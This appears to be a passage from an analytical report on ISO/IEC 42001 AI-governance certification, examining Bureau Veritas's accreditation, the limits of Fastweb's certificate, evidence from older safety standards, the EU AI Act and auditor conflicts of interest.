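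| Certification body | Accreditation body | Date of decision or announcement |
|---|---|---|
| A-LIGN | Not named in its announcement's opening | 23 October 2024 |
| BSI | RvA (Netherlands) | December 2024 |
| DEKRA | ANAB (United States) | 4 November 2025 |
| BSI | UKAS (United Kingdom) | 17 November 2025 |
| Bureau Veritas, RINA Services and Certiquality | Accredia (Italy) | 13 July 2026 |

Two other large competitors hold accreditation. DNV, a Norwegian group, had obtained it from RvA by February 2025. LRQA, a British company, has it from UKAS and must have received it after BSI did.

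An organisation that needed an accredited certificate in 2025 could choose other certification bodies. Bureau Veritas may have lost some clients as a result, but the delay in its accreditation is poor evidence about the quality of its audits. Accredia published its detailed requirements only in February 2026 and accredited three certification bodies on the same day five months later. Bureau Veritas could have applied in another country, as several of its competitors did, and it has not explained why it chose Accredia for this standard.

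The early accreditations also rested on less settled rules, because ISO/IEC 42006 was not published until 7 July 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025). A-LIGN and BSI had obtained their first accreditations months before, so their assessors could not have used the final text. Bureau Veritas could not have used it for the Dubai Police or Fastweb audits either, since it issued Fastweb's certificate the day the standard was published. The standard had been available for a year by the time Accredia accredited the Italian branch.

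## What a certificate shows about the safety of an AI system

In Fastweb's published certificate, Bureau Veritas (2025) certifies that it audited Fastweb's management system and found it in accordance with the standard. Fastweb's language model appears only in the description of the scope.

### The Fastweb certificate, line by line

| Line on the certificate | What follows | What does not follow |
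|---|---|---|
| The management system accords with ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The auditors accepted Fastweb's policies, responsibilities, assessments and controls | Any AI system reached a particular level of performance |
| Scope: AI systems from design to maintenance, including the model FastwebMIIA | The auditors could examine the work behind the model | The auditors tested the model |
| Sites: Milan and Ponte San Pietro | The finding applies to the AI work at these two sites | The finding applies to AI work elsewhere |
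| Audit date: 21 June 2025 | The finding describes the system at about that time | The system worked equally well a year later |
| Validity: 7 July 2025 to 6 July 2028 | The certificate can run for three years if the system keeps operating satisfactorily | Bureau Veritas has approved every change in those years |

The certificate's broad scope covers training, fine-tuning, validation and monitoring of AI for Fastweb's internal processes, private customers, companies and public administration. Fastweb included model training, which a firm looking for an easy certificate might have left out. However, the certificate gives no version number for FastwebMIIA, so a customer cannot tell which version existed at the time of the audit.

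The phrase "trained on verified data" in the scope describes the language models Fastweb offers, and it is easy to misread. The certificate does not state who verified the data, how they did it, or whether the auditors looked at any of it.

The certificate lists no tests of the model's accuracy, bias, or robustness to unusual or hostile inputs. It also lists no tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Fastweb may well have run such tests, and the auditors may have read the results, but a customer with only the certificate does not know what Fastweb tested or which results it considered good enough.

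The statement of applicability would help, but the certificate does not identify one. ISO/IEC 42006 would now require it to do so. The certificate refers readers to Fastweb for further details of the scope.

The same limits apply to other holders. When Suprema, a South Korean maker of biometric door-entry systems, obtained a certificate in July 2026, the scope named its product lines. As Lagonsin (2026), in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, pointed out, the standard still assesses how an organisation governs AI rather than how well a product performs. A building manager who wants to know how often a Suprema reader admits the wrong person needs test results. (The article does not name Suprema's certification body.)

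### From good management to a safe system

A customer might still reason that a well-managed developer probably makes safe systems. This is a sensible thought, but it depends on four premises:

1. The certificate covers the AI system that the customer cares about.
2. The practice that the auditors sampled is typical.
3. The developer's own risk criteria are adequate.
4. Good processes lead to safe systems.

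Scope is the easiest of these to check. A customer of FastwebMIIA can find the model's name on the certificate, but people outside Dubai Police cannot do the same for its systems. Suppose the CV-screening firm from the earlier example also sells a tool that scores video interviews, but certifies only its work on CVs. An employer who buys the interview tool could see the firm's announcement and assume the certificate covers that tool. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a client cannot leave out significant risks of a system within the scope, but the firm probably does not have to include a separate product.

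It is harder to know whether the sample is typical. The firm knows when the auditors are coming and can tidy up beforehand, but it would struggle to invent a year of consistent release records in a week, and the auditors can compare those records with what junior staff tell them. The gap between audits is a bigger difficulty. A firm that updates its model every month will release about a dozen versions between annual audits, and it could skip a test on any of them under pressure from a customer.

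The developer's own criteria can be too lax even if it follows them. Suppose the CV firm allows the shortlisting rates for men and women to differ by up to ten percentage points, and its tool shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women. The nine-point gap is within the limit, so the firm records the comparison and approves the release, as its procedure requires, even though women are 30% less likely than men to be shortlisted.

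A defender of certification could reply that the auditors would ask why the firm chose ten points, and that the firm must take discrimination law into account. In its February 2026 circular, Accredia requires certification bodies to show that they know and apply the technical standards that accompany ISO/IEC 42001, including documents on bias, the robustness of neural networks and the measurement of classification performance. An auditor who knows this material is better able to challenge a weak limit. But Accredia does not tell auditors to make the measurements themselves, and its circular came eight months after Fastweb's audit.

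The last premise, that good processes lead to safe systems, concerns engineering more than auditing. A release procedure is good at catching faults that somebody has anticipated, such as a missing test or an unapproved data change. It helps less when nobody knows which test would reveal the fault. People can type almost anything into a language model, so a developer can complete every planned test and still release a model that fails on a request nobody tried.

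The standard does require monitoring and corrective action, which should help a developer notice such a failure and prevent a repeat. This is useful for many products, but it is much less reassuring if the first failure could be catastrophic, because the developer would have no chance to learn from it.

Small doubts about each premise also add up. If a customer gives each one a 90% chance of being true, assuming that the previous ones are true, the probability that all four hold is:

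0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

If each premise has a 70% chance of being true, the probability that all of them are true falls to 0.24. These figures are illustrative and are not the probability that the system is safe. A system can be safe even if one of the premises is false, but the customer would then need other evidence to know that it is safe.

### Evidence from older standards

Bureau Veritas claims more in its marketing than on its certificates. It writes on its service page that certification puts safeguards into operation that lead to "fewer operational incidents" and "faster issue triage", but gives no data for either claim. Older management standards offer a way to judge whether the claim about incidents is plausible. The most relevant is OHSAS 18001, an occupational health and safety standard on which the current ISO 45001 is based.

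Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined 1995 to 2016 records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, then compared how injuries changed in the two groups. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups equally.

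Suppose certified workplaces go from 10 injuries a year to 7.2 while their matches go from 10 to 9. The certified workplaces would probably have had about 9 injuries without certification, so the estimated effect is a 20% reduction, from 9 to 7.2. Viswanathan and colleagues found a 20% reduction in all injury and illness cases, and a 24% reduction in cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work.

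According to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), the researchers also found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. Each additional injury or illness case was associated with a 21% decline in the probability of adopting the standard over the next two years, and each case serious enough to keep someone off work with a 36% decline. A buyer may not mind whether certification made a supplier safer or the supplier was already safe. But this selection effect could weaken if customers start to demand certificates, since careless suppliers would then have a reason to get one too.

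This is good evidence that certification against a management standard can reduce harm, but Bureau Veritas overstates it when it writes that the research "eliminates all doubt". Matching can account only for differences that the researchers can observe. If a factory hires an excellent safety manager who cuts injuries and applies for certification, the researchers may attribute the drop in injuries to the certificate. The sample was also fairly small, at roughly 300 certified establishments according to BSI. An association of certification bodies supplied the certification data, although the injury figures came from a government survey.

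*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) examined 211 certified manufacturers listed in the United States and found that safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability all improved after certification. The gains were larger in firms with more complex and tightly coupled operations, where trouble in one part can spread quickly to others. But a speaker in LRQA's *The Future in Focus* notes that earlier research, on much smaller numbers of organisations, found both negative and positive effects. Some of that research also used data for whole firms when only parts of them were certified, which makes any effect of certification harder to isolate.

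It is unclear how far these results carry over to AI. Employers have counted injuries for decades and understand most of the hazards, such as unguarded machines. A person hurt at work usually knows it, and so does the employer, but a job applicant may never find out that a CV tool wrongly rejected them. The tool's developer could therefore record few incidents only because few people complain. To support its claim about AI, Bureau Veritas would need to compare incidents at certified organisations and similar uncertified ones, using the same definition of an incident and the same effort to find them.

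### The separate audit with direct testing

The AI systems audit that Bureau Veritas launched in April 2026 examines AI systems themselves. It consists of a pre-audit, a document review, an on-site audit and direct testing. It covers eight areas: security, robustness, data privacy, governance, fairness, explainability, controllability and transparency. The client receives a report on its AI maturity, not an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

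Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, supplied the underlying tool, AI Risk Intelligence, which automates the document review and the testing. Bureau Veritas says this cuts an audit from several weeks to a few days. The company planned to start in the second quarter of 2026 in France, the United Kingdom, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries.

This audit could give more useful evidence than the certificate to someone worried about a particular system, because a test can reveal a fault that the developer's own procedures missed. The CV firm might learn, for example, that its tool ranks an identical CV lower when the applicant has a foreign name. How much the audit shows would depend on which tests Bureau Veritas runs and what it counts as a poor result, and it specifies neither in its announcement. Dangerous capabilities are not one of the eight pillars,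 although the security tests might cover some of them. A test result also applies only to the version tested, so the firm would still need a sound process for later releases, which is what the certification assesses.

Bureau Veritas may find it awkward to sell both certification and its AI systems audit to the same client, though. In the audit, its auditors recommend how to fix the problems they find. Bureau Veritas is not allowed to advise the clients it certifies to ISO/IEC 42001, so it would have to keep those recommendations from becoming advice, and it does not explain how in its announcement. Its partnership with AWS raises a smaller question about impartiality, since some clients will run their AI on AWS's cloud.

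### Status under the EU AI Act

Bureau Veritas presents the AI systems audit as a way to assess compliance with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It is more cautious about ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which it says can "support" compliance efforts. That caution is justified because the standard is voluntary and following it does not give an organisation any special status under the Act.

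If a system complies with a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and must prove otherwise if they disagree. The presumption applies once the Commission, which asks the European standards organisations to write the standard, has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires. The vocabulary alone can cause confusion, since the CV firm is a "producer" in ISO/IEC 42006's table of audit times but a "provider" under the Act.

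The Commission therefore asked for a new standard, EN 18286, which sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it especially to Article 17 of the Act, which applies to providers of high-risk systems, including those used in hiring. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, adopted it on 12 July 2026, the day before Accredia accredited Bureau Veritas for ISO/IEC 42001. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

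For a European provider that wants legal certainty about Article 17, EN 18286 is now a better option than ISO/IEC 42001. Much of the work behind an existing certificate, such as testing records and assigned responsibilities, should still be useful, but the provider would have to check it against EN 18286 clause by clause. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, gave providers more time by postponing the Act's obligations for high-risk systems.

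EN 18286 is itself a management standard. The Commission's request for standards lists accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, human oversight and dataset quality as separate items. So even under the Act, a provider that has shown it has a suitable quality management system has not yet shown that its AI system is accurate or robust.

### Who pays the auditor

All of this assumes that the auditors report what they find. The client chooses and pays its certification body, and can switch to another when the contract ends. A certification body known for strictness might lose business to a more lenient one.

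Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied what this arrangement did to environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned half of those in each region to a reformed system with four changes:

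- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements.
- An independent agency revisited a random sample of plants without warning and repeated the measurements. Each reading had a 20% chance of such a check.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The reform made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at plants under the reform, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest people. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites.

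Gujarat's rules already required auditors to be recertified every two years, barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, some audits cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include, which suggests that the auditors skipped some of the measurements.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 addresses conflicts of interest mainly by separating auditing from consulting and from the certification decision. The separation makes it harder for a single auditor who favors a client to get it certified. It does less to reduce commercial pressure on the certification body as a whole, which still depends on the client's fee.

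Bureau Veritas is in a better position than the Gujarat auditors were. It has a valuable international reputation to protect, Accredia supervises the accredited branch, and ISO/IEC 42006's minimum audit times make it harder to compete by doing cursory audits. There is no public evidence that Bureau Veritas has been lenient with an ISO/IEC 42001 client. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and they could not separate the effects of the four changes because they introduced them together.

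Accredia's supervision differs from the Gujarat reform in that its assessors accompany auditors, who know they are being watched, whereas the agency in Gujarat came back unannounced after the auditor had left. Accredia could copy this by sending a second team to a random sample of certified organisations, but the results would be harder to interpret. A second measurement of a chimney's emissions can show that the first was false, but if two teams disagree about whether a missing bias test is a major nonconformity, one may have been lenient, or both may have judged honestly.
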